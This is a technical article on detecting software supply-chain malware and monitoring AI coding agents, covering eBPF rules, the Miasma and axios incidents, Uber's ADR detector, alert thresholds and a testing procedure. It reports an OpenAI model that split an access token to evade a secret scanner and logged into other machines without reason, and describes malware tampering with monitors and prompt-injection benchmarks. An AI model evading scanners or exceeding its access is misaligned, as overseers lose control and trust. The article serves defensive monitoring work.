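The two downloaded files have different names and hashes, but this doesn't help a monitor with no earlier record of either. The event types first differ at step 6, when the malicious program is already running. An EDR rule that blocked any newly downloaded program at step 4 would stop both packages.

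The destination doesn't help much, because both packages contact GitHub. A baseline of earlier destinations is also least reliable just after an update. StepSecurity's *How should I reduce the number of Harden-Runner anomalous endpoint alerts* lists dependency updates among the common causes of unexpected alerts, since a new version may contact new hosts for legitimate reasons. Better signals are credential files read by a process that npm started, several kinds of credentials read together, files written outside the project, and new commands that will start automatically.

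### Rules about ancestry

cicd-sensor is an open-source eBPF sensor for GitHub Actions and GitLab's CI/CD service, created by Hiroki Suezawa. It is still a pre-release, but its documentation is a clear illustration of how install-time rules work.

Each event includes a list of the process's ancestors, which a rule can search. Suppose an install script starts a shell, and the shell runs `cat ~/.npmrc` to print a file that often holds an npm access token. The ancestors of `cat` are the shell, npm and the runner's software. A rule can fire when a process reads `.npmrc` and has an ancestor named `npm` with the argument `install`. If a developer runs the same `cat` command in a separate step, npm is not an ancestor and the rule does not fire.

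Such a rule first has to recognise an install. The example in cicd-sensor's *CEL conditions* matches the word `install`, so it would miss `npm ci`, the command that many build pipelines use. The rule in Datadog Security Labs' *A runtime security approach to detecting supply chain attacks* (2025) covers a dozen spellings, including the misspelling `isntall`, but also omits `npm ci`. cicd-sensor's separate baseline rules may be broader than its example. A team can test its rules by running each install command it uses and confirming that the monitor marks the processes that follow.

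Datadog Security Labs' rule gives each install a random key, which every descendant process inherits. The key resembles a causal label but covers only one install. Datadog's service groups all alerts with the same key and raises a stronger alert if they involve more than two attack tactics, such as searching the machine, reading credentials and sending data out. The tactics can occur in any order, so the rule can match malware that Datadog has not analysed.

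Datadog tested its rule on a simulation of Shai-Hulud, a worm that compromised more than 500 npm packages in September 2025. Shai-Hulud downloaded TruffleHog, a legitimate program that searches for exposed secrets. A security team may run TruffleHog every day, but there is little reason for an install script to run it. The simulation shows that ancestry can distinguish these uses. However, Datadog sells the monitor and reports no results for harmless packages.

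EDR can also use process ancestry. Elastic (2026) publishes a rule that raises a critical alert when its EDR product, Elastic Defend, has already flagged a process descended from an npm, Python or Rust package command. This suggests that install-time detection does not require a product made for build pipelines, although the rule does not add the job's name or history.

### Counting kinds of credential

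Reading a single credential file is weak evidence of theft, because some installs need a credential to reach a private package. cicd-sensor therefore lets a team record weak signals with the action `collect` and combine them in a correlation rule.

One example in cicd-sensor's *Correlation* uses four categories of credential: cloud services, package registries, version control and AI development tools. Let n be the number of matching events in a category during the job. The rule calculates:

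K = [n(cloud) ≥ 1] + [n(registry) ≥ 1] + [n(version control) ≥ 1] + [n(AI tools) ≥ 1]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The rule fires when K is greater than 1, so repeated reads in one category cannot trigger it. The table shows why this is better than counting every read.

| Install | Total reads | K | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helper program reads a registry token nine times | 9 | 1 | No alert |
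| A malicious script reads one cloud key and one registry token | 2 | 2 | Alert |

A rule that required five reads in total would flag the harmless helper and miss the theft.

Combining signals is less effective when routine tasks produce them together. Another example rule in the same guide fires if a job runs `curl` or `wget` and any process reads `.npmrc`. But npm itself reads that file, so a job that downloads a tool with `curl` and then installs packages could trigger the rule. Two unrelated signals that each appear in 10% of harmless jobs will appear together in about 1%, but if the same routine task causes both, they could appear together in close to 10%.

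The credential rule also misses secrets a program can get without opening a file. An install script inherits the environment variables of the process that started it, which on a build runner often contain secrets. A program on a cloud server can also request a temporary credential from the provider's metadata service, a local network address that supplies information about the server. The monitor can record that connection but needs a separate rule for it.

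### Harmless packages that break the rules

Each of the four signals has legitimate causes. The exceptions below are narrower than exempting the whole package.

| Rule | Harmless install that breaks it | Possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| A descendant of npm reads a credential file | A project depends on a private git repository, so npm starts git, which uses an SSH key | Allow git's SSH program to use that key with the company's git server |
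| A job reads several kinds of credential | A company's install script uses a cloud key to get a temporary registry token, and npm then reads the token | Allow the reviewed script in the repositories that need it |
| An install writes outside the project | Puppeteer, a browser automation package, saves a browser in a cache in the home directory | Allow writes to that cache |
| An install adds an automatic command | Husky, a tool for managing git hooks, sets up commands that run before each commit | Allow the hook commands that a person has reviewed |

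If a team exempts Puppeteer from every rule, an attacker who takes over Puppeteer gets the same exemption. An exception should therefore specify the program, the file and, where possible, the network destination. It may still need updating after a legitimate release, because a package can move its cache or change its helper program.

*BETA DETECTION* (Beardslee, 2026), a post on the security company Securonix's forum, gives a rule for detecting Node.js programs that read developer or cloud credentials. Even though the rule is limited to one programming language, it can raise false alarms, because many deployment tools run on Node.js and need those files. Requiring that an install command started the program, directly or indirectly, would remove many of these false alarms, but the rule would then miss a malicious package that first reads the files when a test loads it.

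Elastic labels its ancestry rule "Noise: Low", but warns in its guidance that normal package installs and builds can trigger it. The rule also counts `cargo build` and `cargo run`, which compile and run Rust projects, as package activity. An alert during ordinary Rust development could therefore become critical. Elastic publishes no false positive rate with the rule, so a team would need to measure the noise on its own builds.

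### Miasma's genuine release

The Miasma campaign is a good test of these rules because its packages came from a trusted source. On 1 June 2026, researchers disclosed malicious releases of npm packages that Red Hat uses for its cloud console. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), an attacker used a compromised GitHub account to add unauthorised commits to the company's repositories.

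The project's own release workflow then published the code through trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts a short-lived token from a named workflow so that the project does not need to store a permanent publishing password. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 affected packages and more than 90 malicious versions. Their signatures correctly showed that they came from Red Hat's workflow, so a check of the build attestation would have passed. A comparison with the previous version, however, could have revealed a new install script.

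Microsoft's analysis describes what happened when someone installed one of these packages:

1. npm ran a script called `index.js` before completing the install. The script was 4.29 MB and contained the main malware in encrypted form.
2. The script downloaded Bun, a legitimate alternative to Node.js, from Bun's official servers.
3. It started Bun through a shell, and Bun ran the decrypted malware.
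4. The malware checked the machine's language and region settings and stopped on some systems. It could also limit itself to build servers.
5. If it continued, it tried to disable security tools and collected credentials. On a GitHub runner, it also searched the memory of the Runner Worker process, as the tj-actions attack had done.
6. It created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the stolen credentials there.
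7. It tried to publish infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained.

A file scanner that examined only the download would have found a genuine copy of Bun. The install script's use of Bun was unusual, but a harmless package could also need it. The later credential reads were much stronger evidence of malware. Miasma looked for GitHub, npm, cloud and other secrets, so a rule that counts how many categories of credentials are read should catch malware like this.

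Securonix has a test rule that detects the search of the Runner Worker's memory, and claims that it produces almost no false positives. This is plausible because a package install has no ordinary reason to extract a runner's secrets from memory. Securonix says the rule cannot cover GitHub's hosted runners because its sensor, Sysmon for Linux, cannot run there. Another sensor, cicd-sensor, can run on a hosted runner as the first step of a job.

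Small errors in an ancestry rule can make it miss an attack. Microsoft describes the process chain as Node.js, then a shell, then Bun, but one of its published search queries requires Node.js to be Bun's immediate parent. The query would miss the chain unless the shell replaced itself with Bun rather than starting it as a child. A rule that searches all ancestors avoids this problem.

Miasma could also interfere with the monitor. It added a line to `/etc/hosts`, a file that maps server names to addresses, to redirect a security product's traffic back to the same machine. This might have stopped the product from sending its records. Microsoft lists this stage before credential theft, so a sudden loss of contact during an install should itself raise an alert.

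Microsoft lists the Defender alerts that apply to each stage, but it does not report which ones fired on victims' machines or how quickly. Public scanning gives a little evidence about speed. Phoenix Security's *Miasma NPM Supply Chain Attack* dates the two publication waves to 10:54 and 13:45 UTC and says two security companies flagged malicious releases within the first hour, so the second wave may have come after the first warning. Phoenix also says the attacker published 96 versions "before detection", which is hard to reconcile with that timing.

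Behavioural rules remain useful after researchers have published the names and hashes of a campaign. Wiz (2026) reports that eight malicious versions of another npm package, released in August, contained an updated Miasma and were available for about three hours. The malware used different repository names but still collected many kinds of credential, posted them to GitHub and tried to spread. A search for the June repository's description could have missed this version, but a rule about credential access might still have detected it.

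### Commands placed in configuration files

Miasma also spread without a malicious package, by adding files directly to GitHub repositories. It did this on 3 June while releasing another 57 infected packages, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*.

These packages hid the command that started the malware in `binding.gyp`, a file that describes how to build a compiled component. If a package contains this file and has no install script of its own, npm normally starts a build automatically. A scanner that checked only the scripts in `package.json` could therefore miss the command. A runtime monitor would still record the processes that npm started.

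In the repositories, the attacker disguised the new files as a dependency update. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a commit that added six files to the project mantine-datatable. One was a malicious script of about 4.3 MB, `.github/setup.js`, and the other five were small configuration files that ran it. Across the campaign, SafeDep found seven such launchers, for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code, npm, Composer and Bundler.

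All seven used the command `node .github/setup.js`. Depending on the tool, it could run when a developer installed dependencies, ran tests, opened the project or started an agent session. A monitor that applied its rules only to descendants of `npm install` would miss the launches from editors and agents.

SafeDep's article says that most tools first ask the developer to trust the project. SafeDep's follow-up, *Miasma Worm*, says that opening an infected repository in one of four tools runs the malware "with no further interaction". So whether a prompt appears probably depends on the tool and on what the developer has already approved. SafeDep still found the malicious script in 123 repositories on 11 June.

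Miasma could also alter an agent's personal settings. Tenable explains that the worm searched the home directory for AI tools' settings files and added a command to `SessionStart`, a list of commands that Claude Code and Gemini CLI run at the start of each session. The next time the developer opened the agent, it would start the malware.

Developers use `SessionStart` commands to prepare their environment, load credentials and check tool versions, so a rule against every new one would interrupt ordinary work. A process descended from npm writing to the agent's personal settings is better evidence of an attack. But when the command arrives in a cloned repository, git writes the file as it would any other project file, so the monitor has to flag the new command for review before an editor or agent runs it.

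Microsoft found that revoking a decoy token used by the worm could trigger deletion of the victim's home directory. A responder should therefore stop the malware and isolate the machine before revoking tokens that the malware may be monitoring.

### The axios trojan

The March 2026 axios attack installed a remote access trojan, which can wait for instructions and so does not need to read credentials during the install. cicd-sensor's credential rule might therefore have had no credential reads to count at first.

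The trojan had to contact the attacker to receive instructions. A strict list of permitted hosts could block that connection if the attacker's server was not on it. A monitor could also look for a new program that keeps running after npm finishes, or a new entry that makes a program start automatically. Either can have a harmless cause, but together they would be unusual for a library that makes web requests.

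The malicious releases were available for about three hours, but a victim had much less time to respond. An install script can start a trojan within seconds, before npm has finished, so the runtime alert has to arrive within those seconds to prevent the attacker from using the machine.

An analyst also needs more than process ancestry to find the responsible package. The trojan came through an added dependency, so the process tree might show only npm, a shell and that dependency's script. npm normally runs each package's script in that package's directory, so if the monitor records the working directory, the analyst can identify the dependency and then trace it to axios in the lockfile.

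Elastic dates its ancestry rule to 31 March 2026, the day of the axios attack, although the rule's description does not mention the incident. The rule raises the priority of an existing alert but does not detect malicious behaviour itself, so it would help only if another Elastic Defend rule had already flagged the trojan.

### Model files and the phase of execution

A downloaded AI model can also contain code. Files in some formats, including Python's pickle, can run commands when a program loads them. A coding agent that loads a downloaded model for a test can therefore start malware without installing a package.

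Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, present ModelShield, which loads and runs a model in a separate process and records its system calls. A monitor has to distinguish calls that the model causes from the many calls that the surrounding software makes. ModelShield does this in three steps:

1. It places a wrapper around each function that loads or runs a model, such as PyTorch's `torch.load()`. When a program calls the function, the wrapper stores an identifier and the current phase, either loading or execution, under the number of the current thread.
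2. Whenever that thread makes a system call, an eBPF program looks up the identifier and phase and attaches them to the record.
3. New threads and processes inherit this information, so ModelShield can still connect their actions to the model.

ModelShield then compares the calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. It uses separate patterns for the two phases because an action that is normal in one can be suspicious in the other. For example, loading a model normally involves reading many files, but answering a request is less likely to require searching the disk.

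An earlier system by Casey and colleagues recorded suspicious system calls during loading but lacked this context. Ali and Case report that 84% of the models it flagged were false positives. Another system, DynaHug, learned from the types and frequency of calls that harmless models made. It monitored only the loading of PyTorch files.

On an independent set of models, ModelShield produced no false positives. It missed some malicious files whose code did not run or did nothing harmful during the test. It detected all 29 published variants that researchers had designed to evade scanners. Half of its scans finished within 12.3 seconds, and 90% within 35.5 seconds.

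Ali and Case then scanned 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. The table shows how many of these models other tools detected or could analyse.

| Tool | Result for ModelShield's 41 finds |
|---|---|
| ModelScan | Detected 29% |
| PickleScan | Detected 56% |
| Fickling | Detected 80% |
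| ModelAudit | Detected 93% |
| DynaHug | Could analyse 12% |

This comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only models that ModelShield found. It cannot show how many malicious models ModelShield missed, or whether another tool would have caught them. Malicious models were rare, at about one in 3,500, so even a false positive rate of 0.1% would have produced roughly 145 false alarms in a scan of that size, compared with 41 real finds.

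The scan used recent uploads, which is more realistic than testing only on old examples. But Ali and Case also use a language model to suggest new patterns from recorded calls, and a person reviews the suggestions. A stricter test would fix the list of patterns first, scan only models uploaded afterwards, and independently check the models that ModelShield classified as safe.

One of the 41 models opened a reverse shell. It had 108 downloads and had been public for three days without detection, so a 48-hour waiting period would not have stopped someone from loading it. Running the model in isolation could expose the behaviour before it reached a developer's laptop.

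A package monitor could also record whether an event occurred during installation, loading or later use. Process ancestry already identifies much of the installation phase. Loading and later use are harder to identify because the package may run inside the same process as the developer's own code. ModelShield can wrap a limited set of model-loading functions, but an ordinary package may provide hundreds of functions.

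### Late code, permitted hosts and late alerts

An attacker can avoid an install-time rule by delaying the harmful code until npm's install process has ended. It might run when a test first loads the package, when a developer opens the editor the next day, or when the finished application reaches a production server. The application may have a legitimate reason to read a cloud key, which makes the malicious read harder to recognise.

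Delays can also break the link between an alert and the install. Elastic's rule examines the last nine minutes of records, so if a program waits longer before doing something suspicious, the records that connect it to npm may be outside that window. A longer search would help while the original process is running, but not if an automatic-start entry has launched the malware again with a different parent. Causal labels on files could restore the connection, but they risk creating false links.

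A test on an isolated machine can also miss code that runs after a delay. Malware may stay inactive in the wrong environment, as Miasma's check of the machine's region shows. The tester can run the package for longer, load it in a real application and repeat the test with different settings, but these measures don't cover every condition an attacker might choose.

Detecting theft in traffic to permitted hosts is another unsolved problem. Miasma sent credentials to GitHub, which many build jobs have to contact. Microsoft also found an inactive function for sending data to Anthropic's API address, which a job that runs Claude Code might already permit. The process and the type of request may still expose the theft, since an install script rarely needs to create a public repository.

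Even an accurate alert may come after the theft. Credential files are small, so a program can read and send one in less than a second. According to cicd-sensor's *RuleSet*, its `terminate` action tries to stop the whole job. This can prevent further damage but cannot recover a credential that has already left the machine. In monitor mode, which the project recommends for a first rollout, the action only records a detection.

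A honeytoken may raise an alert later still, when the malware tests the stolen credentials. Miasma checked whether npm tokens worked, so a decoy token might have exposed it. But the attacker could have obtained the developer's real tokens at the same time.

Organisations can reduce this risk by keeping credentials away from package installs. Microsoft recommends switching off install scripts, and Red Hat says its publication process strips them before deploying to its cloud console. The package's ordinary code may still run later, so a team can also install and test new packages on a runner without release credentials. Giving a secret only to a later step in the same job protects it less well, because malicious code from the install may search the Runner Worker's memory for the whole job's secrets.

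## Setting alert thresholds and testing the detector

Nearly every package that a developer or an agent installs is harmless, so even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a company's laptops and build runners fetch 500,000 packages, one of which is malicious. A detector with 90% recall has a 90% chance of flagging the malicious package. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it will also flag about 500 harmless ones.

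| Packages | Number | Expected alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1 | 0.9 |
| Harmless | 499,999 | 500 |

The precision, or share of alerts that are real, is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 500) ≈ 0.18%

This detector classifies 99.9% of packages correctly, but an analyst would have to search more than 500 alerts for the attack. At ten minutes per alert, that would take over 80 hours, with a 10% chance that the malicious package is not among the alerts.

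Better recall would hardly help. Even a detector that never missed an attack would have a precision of only 0.2%. For half of all alerts to be real, the expected number of false alarms has to fall to 0.9:

f × 499,999 = 0.9, so f ≈ 0.0000018

The false positive rate f would have to be about 1.8 in a million, more than 500 times lower than before. In general, if a share π of events are attacks and the detector's recall is r, then:

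precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When attacks are rare, half the alerts are real only if the false positive rate f is about equal to πr, where π is the base rate of attacks and r is the fraction of attacks detected. The false positive rate therefore has to be roughly as low as the base rate.

A team can also reduce the number of harmless packages the detector examines. If 95% of the fetches match a lockfile that a person has reviewed, the team could exempt them and check only the remaining 25,000. The detector would then raise about 25 false alarms, and its precision would be 3.5%, as long as the malicious package was not among the exempted ones.

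Requiring two checks to agree can help much more. If their errors were independent, two checks that each had a 0.1% false positive rate would both flag only one harmless package in a million. But one routine task may set off both checks, as with cicd-sensor's combined rules.

### How many false alarms people accept

PyPI's administrators have described having very little time to review malware alerts. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher for *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*. An administrator would spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at about one minute per alert. PyPI received around 20,000 releases a week and removed about 20 malicious packages, so reviewing the real cases alone would take all 20 minutes.

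The administrators considered a false positive rate of 0.01% too high, even though it would have meant only two false alarms a week. They wanted at most 0.001% from a scanner that checks packages after publication, and an even lower rate from one that blocks publication. A blocking scanner would also need an appeals process. They were willing to miss attacks because they mainly wanted to clear out frequent, low-effort malware. The three tools that Vu and colleagues tested flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages, depending on the tool and the files it scanned.

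PyPI's situation has changed since those interviews. It handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, about 40 a week, and dealt with 66% of them within four hours (PyPI, 2025). According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, this work depends on one full-time safety engineer, a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters. Administrators can also now quarantine a project, which stops people from easily installing it but does not delete anything (PyPI, 2024). A false alarm therefore does less harm, because administrators can reverse the quarantine.

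A company that uses a few hundred packages can accept a much higher false positive rate than a registry can. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) tested one detector at several thresholds on 37 days of PyPI uploads. The detector examines a package's code without running it.

| False positive rate | Malicious packages found (of 216) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
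| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% |

At the strictest of these settings, the detector classified 99.78% of packages correctly. A program that never raised an alarm would have classified 99.76% correctly, so overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a detector of rare attacks. Precision was 53.2%, much higher than in the illustration, because malicious uploads were more common, at roughly one in 425.

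The researchers then used the 10% setting on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company depended on. It raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, or 1.24 a day. Reviewing them would have taken only a few minutes a day. The false positive rate was 2.9% rather than 10%, perhaps because the company used better-established packages than the average PyPI upload. None of the releases was malicious, so the precision was zero and the trial could not show whether the detector would have caught an attack on the company.

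A team can therefore start from the number of alerts it has time to review. If the 500,000 fetches in the illustration happen in one week and the team can review 50 false alarms, the highest acceptable false positive rate is 50 / 500,000, or 0.01%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be real.

People may also become less careful as harmless alerts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not risking their own files, and Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative. Still, the decline suggests that a team should not expect an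 analyst to examine the fiftieth alert of the day as carefully as the first.

### Uber's ADR system

Uber has published an unusually detailed account of Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR), a monitor for coding agents that is in daily use. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reached over 7,200 machines and 10,000 agent sessions a day during more than ten months of use.

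ADR's sensor runs once an hour on employees' computers and takes about 0.18 seconds. It reads the logs and databases kept there by the coding agents Cursor, Claude Code and Cline. It uses these to reconstruct each session, including the user's prompts, the model's recorded reasoning, and the calls to MCP tools and their results. It also records the installed packages and the configuration of MCP servers. The published version, Uber's *ADR Sensor*, can also read logs from Codex, Claude Desktop's agent mode and the Warp terminal.

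The detector works in two stages:

1. A cheaper model, GPT-4o in the published tests, looks for warning signs such as requests for credentials or phrases typical of prompt injection. Its instructions are to pass on anything that is not clearly harmless.
2. A more expensive model, Claude Sonnet 4, investigates the remaining sessions. It can look up the source code of an MCP tool, a collection of known attack techniques and the company's policies.

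Before deployment, Uber also uses a program called the Explorer to generate new attacks. One model proposes variations on known attacks, and another tries them in an isolated environment. The Explorer scores each attack by this formula:

F = ε × σ × τ^1.2

Here ε measures how far the attack progressed, σ how harmless it appeared and τ how much damage it could do. The exponent gives extra weight to damage, so doubling τ multiplies the score by about 2.3. The highest-scoring attacks are the basis for further variations, and a third model turns the useful ones into guidance for the detector's second stage.

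Li and colleagues tested the detector on ADR-Bench, their own collection of 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks, which average 28.5 tool calls each. They also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The table compares ADR with three other detectors that they adapted for the tests.

| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks found (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks found (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) |
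|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

The first stage saves time and money but misses some attacks. It settled 40.7% of the ADR-Bench tasks alone, averaging 2.3 seconds, compared with 29.7 seconds for tasks that went to the second stage. When the researchers removed the first stage and sent every task to the stronger model, recall rose from 66.7% to 80.5%, but the detector raised two false alarms, cost 29% more per task and took 52% longer. The cheaper model must therefore have classified some attacks as clearly harmless, despite its cautious instructions.

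### What the benchmark results establish

ADR raised no false alarms on ADR-Bench, but 260 harmless tasks are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 260 independent tasks is (1 − f)^260. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence limit:

(1 − f)^260 = 0.05, so f ≈ 1.15%

At 10,000 sessions a day, a false alarm rate of 1.15% would produce about 115 false alarms. Uber's use of agents has grown to more than 200,000 sessions a day, according to the slides for Hu, Li and colleagues' conference talk (2026), and the same rate would then produce about 2,300. The true rate may be far lower, but the benchmark cannot show that.

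If a detector raises no false alarms in n harmless tests, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that it would raise at most one false alarm a day at Uber's earlier volume would therefore take about 30,000 harmless sessions without an alarm. Showing the rate of 1.8 in a million from the illustration would take about 1.7 million harmless package fetches without an alarm.

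ADR's recall is also uncertain, since finding 28 of 42 attacks gives a 95% confidence interval of 50.5% to 80.4%. ADR found all nine attacks in two of the benchmark's five categories, evading security controls and disrupting operations. But it found only one of the five attacks in which an agent misused permissions or another agent's identity. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the misses matter because a coding agent on a laptop has many permissions to misuse.

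Li and colleagues report three false alarms in 93 AgentDojo tasks, but 38 of those tasks were attacks and could not produce a false alarm. The false alarm rate on the 55 harmless tasks was 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 15.1%), compared with 3.2% if all 93 tasks are counted.

The confidence intervals are valid only if the tasks resemble the sessions the detector will encounter, which is doubtful for ADR-Bench. The same researchers built the system and the benchmark, and they used one list of 17 attack techniques to organise both the benchmark and the detector's threat guidance. GPT-4 wrote some of the harmless tasks. AgentDojo is a more independent test, but it covers only prompt injection.

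### Results from Uber's daily use

In production, analysts classed 34% of ADR's alerts as real problems and 49% as false alarms. The other 17% were accurate detections of harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers. Li and colleagues attribute many false alarms to long sessions, such as those in which an agent analysed a large codebase. Benchmark tasks may be shorter and easier to classify.

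These percentages are not enough to calculate a false positive rate, because the paper does not report the number of alerts. A rate of 1.15% seems too high, though. At that rate there would be 115 false alarms a day, and the percentages would imply about 80 real problems a day, but the paper mentions hundreds of serious credential exposures in total. Even so, there were soon more credential alerts than analysts could review. The paper does not estimate how many attacks ADR missed in production.

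The paper's best-known figure, a precision of 97.2%, is for a different component. Uber added a hook to Cursor and Claude Code that scans a prompt before the agent sends it to the model. The hook looks for strings that match known credential formats or appear random, and it can block the prompt. It flagged 212 different strings in hundreds of thousands of sessions, of which 206 were real credentials and six were not:

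206 / 212 ≈ 97.2%

This figure doesn't measure how well ADR's two models detect attacks. It also doesn't measure the share of exposed credentials that the hook caught, because nobody counted the ones it missed. The researchers counted each string once, so a harmless example key that appeared in 500 prompts would count as one error, even though it could have interrupted 500 people.

Uber needed the hook because ADR's alerts often came after a credential had left the company. The sensor runs hourly, so if a theft can happen at any time, the next run is on average 30 minutes away, too late to stop a theft that takes seconds.

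A popular package can also reach many machines in an hour. Malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and the first report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes (PyPI, 2026). Larson (2026) counts 119,000 compromised downloads before the quarantine, or almost 800 a minute. An hourly sensor could have helped a company find the machines that had installed the package, but it could not have protected the first ones.

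Hu and colleagues also call for controls that intervene before an agent acts. They found that prompt injection was surprisingly rare at Uber, but supply-chain attacks were "not rare". A team that sees a similar pattern of attacks would learn more from testing its monitor on malicious packages than on another prompt-injection benchmark.

### Single actions, sessions and sequences

To interpret a false positive rate, a team needs to know what the detector counts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives rates for single actions. Auto mode's classifier uses a quick model to flag actions, then a slower check to review the flagged ones. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But in a small sample of 52 real unauthorised actions, the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

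A rate of 0.4% sounds low, but a session contains many actions. If each of 100 harmless calls has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the session is:

1 − 0.996^100 ≈ 33%

Real errors tend to cluster in particular sessions, so the actual figure would probably be lower. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto contained at least one blocked action, but it does not say how many of the blocks were justified.

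These errors are tolerable in Claude Code because the agent usually only has to retry once after a false alarm. But at a rate of 0.4%, 10,000 sessions a day with 100 calls each would produce 4,000 false alarms, too many to send to an analyst. A team should therefore set a stricter threshold for waking an analyst or ending a build than for making the agent retry. Claude Code also counts blocks across the session. After three in a row or 20 in total, it prompts the user to take over, or ends the process if no user is present.

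Some attacks and mistakes become clear only when several actions are viewed together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work for very long periods. While trying to solve a problem, the model looked for other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so that the scanner never found the complete token.

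A monitor that examines each command separately might not flag one that stores a piece of text or joins two pieces. The blocked attempt, followed by the disguised token and another request, is much stronger evidence of evasion. The model also wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was avoiding the scanner, but a monitor can't count on such a statement.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops. If the model appears to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were low in severity.

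OpenAI gives no detection rate or false positive rate, and it judged the severity itself. In one missed case, the model, without a good reason, logged in to its user's other machines and tried to log in to other employees' machines. Many security teams would want an alert for that. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and later tuned it to interrupt users less often.

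According to OpenAI figures reported by IT Brief UK, the company's monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sequences over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is at most one such alert per 10,000 sequences, or about seven a day, which a team can review. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but it may have missed cases that employees didn't notice either.

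Waiting for a sequence of actions to become suspicious gives an attacker time, so a monitor should immediately block any action that no task could justify. For ambiguous actions, it can combine evidence from the whole session and report it in one alert. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that could not sign in because a certificate had expired. The agent printed credentials, set off EDR alerts, found SSH keys and used them to explore other development machines. An analyst would understand this faster from one alert that lists the steps in order than from a dozen separate alerts.

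A session can also be too short a unit. In AgentLoupe's test, for example, connecting the scheduled job to the agent's earlier work required a causal label.

### A test procedure

A team should test the monitor on its own machines, since published results come from other people's tasks and settings. The public code for Uber's *ADR* includes the sensor, the detector and a benchmark that now has 303 tasks, with fake credentials and simulated services, but it leaves out the Explorer and the component that blocks actions. The benchmark is a useful starting point for testing agents that use MCP tools, but a team also needs tests of package installs and build jobs.

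1. **Prepare a safe environment.** Use a separate laptop and runner with the same monitor and agent versions as the real ones, but no real credentials. Set up a private package registry and a server to receive "stolen" data. Before each test, write down which records and alerts should appear.

2. **Replay known incidents without the malware.** For a malicious package, write an install script that reads a fake `.npmrc` and a fake cloud key and sends them to the test server. For the tj-actions attack, search the memory of a dummy process for a planted word. For prompt injection, put a harmless instruction in a README or an issue. Uber emulated an attack in which an email created a support ticket with hidden instructions, and Cursor then read the ticket.

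3. **Vary the attacks.** Run the same action through another tool, from a script the agent has written, and after a delay. Split the fake key into pieces before sending it. Repeat the tests that involve a model, because, as OpenAI notes of its own replays, the model may not misbehave every time. Count a run as a missed attack only if the harmful action took place. Twenty repeats of one attack show how consistently the monitor catches that attack, but say little about others.

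4. **Run ordinary work and count the false alarms.** Let the monitor record alerts without blocking anything for several weeks. Include deployments, dependency updates, browser automation and scripts that behave like agents, such as the twins that Canale and Soulis used. Record the number of harmless sessions as well as the number of alerts. A team of 50 developers with ten sessions each per day would need 60 working days to reach 30,000 sessions.

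5. **Set the threshold from these results.** If the detector gives each session a score, rank the harmless sessions. Suppose the trial lasts 20 days and the team can review five false alarms a day. The threshold should then let through no more than the 100 highest-scoring harmless sessions. Check it against the following weeks, because a threshold usually performs best on the data used to choose it. Then rerun the attacks to find out how many the monitor still catches.

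6. **Plant decoy credentials.** Put a honeytoken where a real cloud key would be, and test two alerts separately, one for a process reading the file and one for someone using the key. Also paste a different fake secret into a prompt and search the central log for it. If the full secret is there, the monitor's redaction has failed.

7. **Measure the delay.** Note when the action took place, when the record reached the server, when the alert appeared and when any block took effect. If the test server received the fake key before the block, the monitor detected the theft but did not prevent it.

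8. **Repeat the tests after every update.** A new version of the agent, its model, the monitor or the rules can change the results. Anthropic compared its agent with Codex and then noted that OpenAI had since released a version that might perform differently. Uber fixes the versions of its detector's models and prompts, and reruns its benchmarks before changing them. Where agents update automatically, the new version number should trigger the tests.

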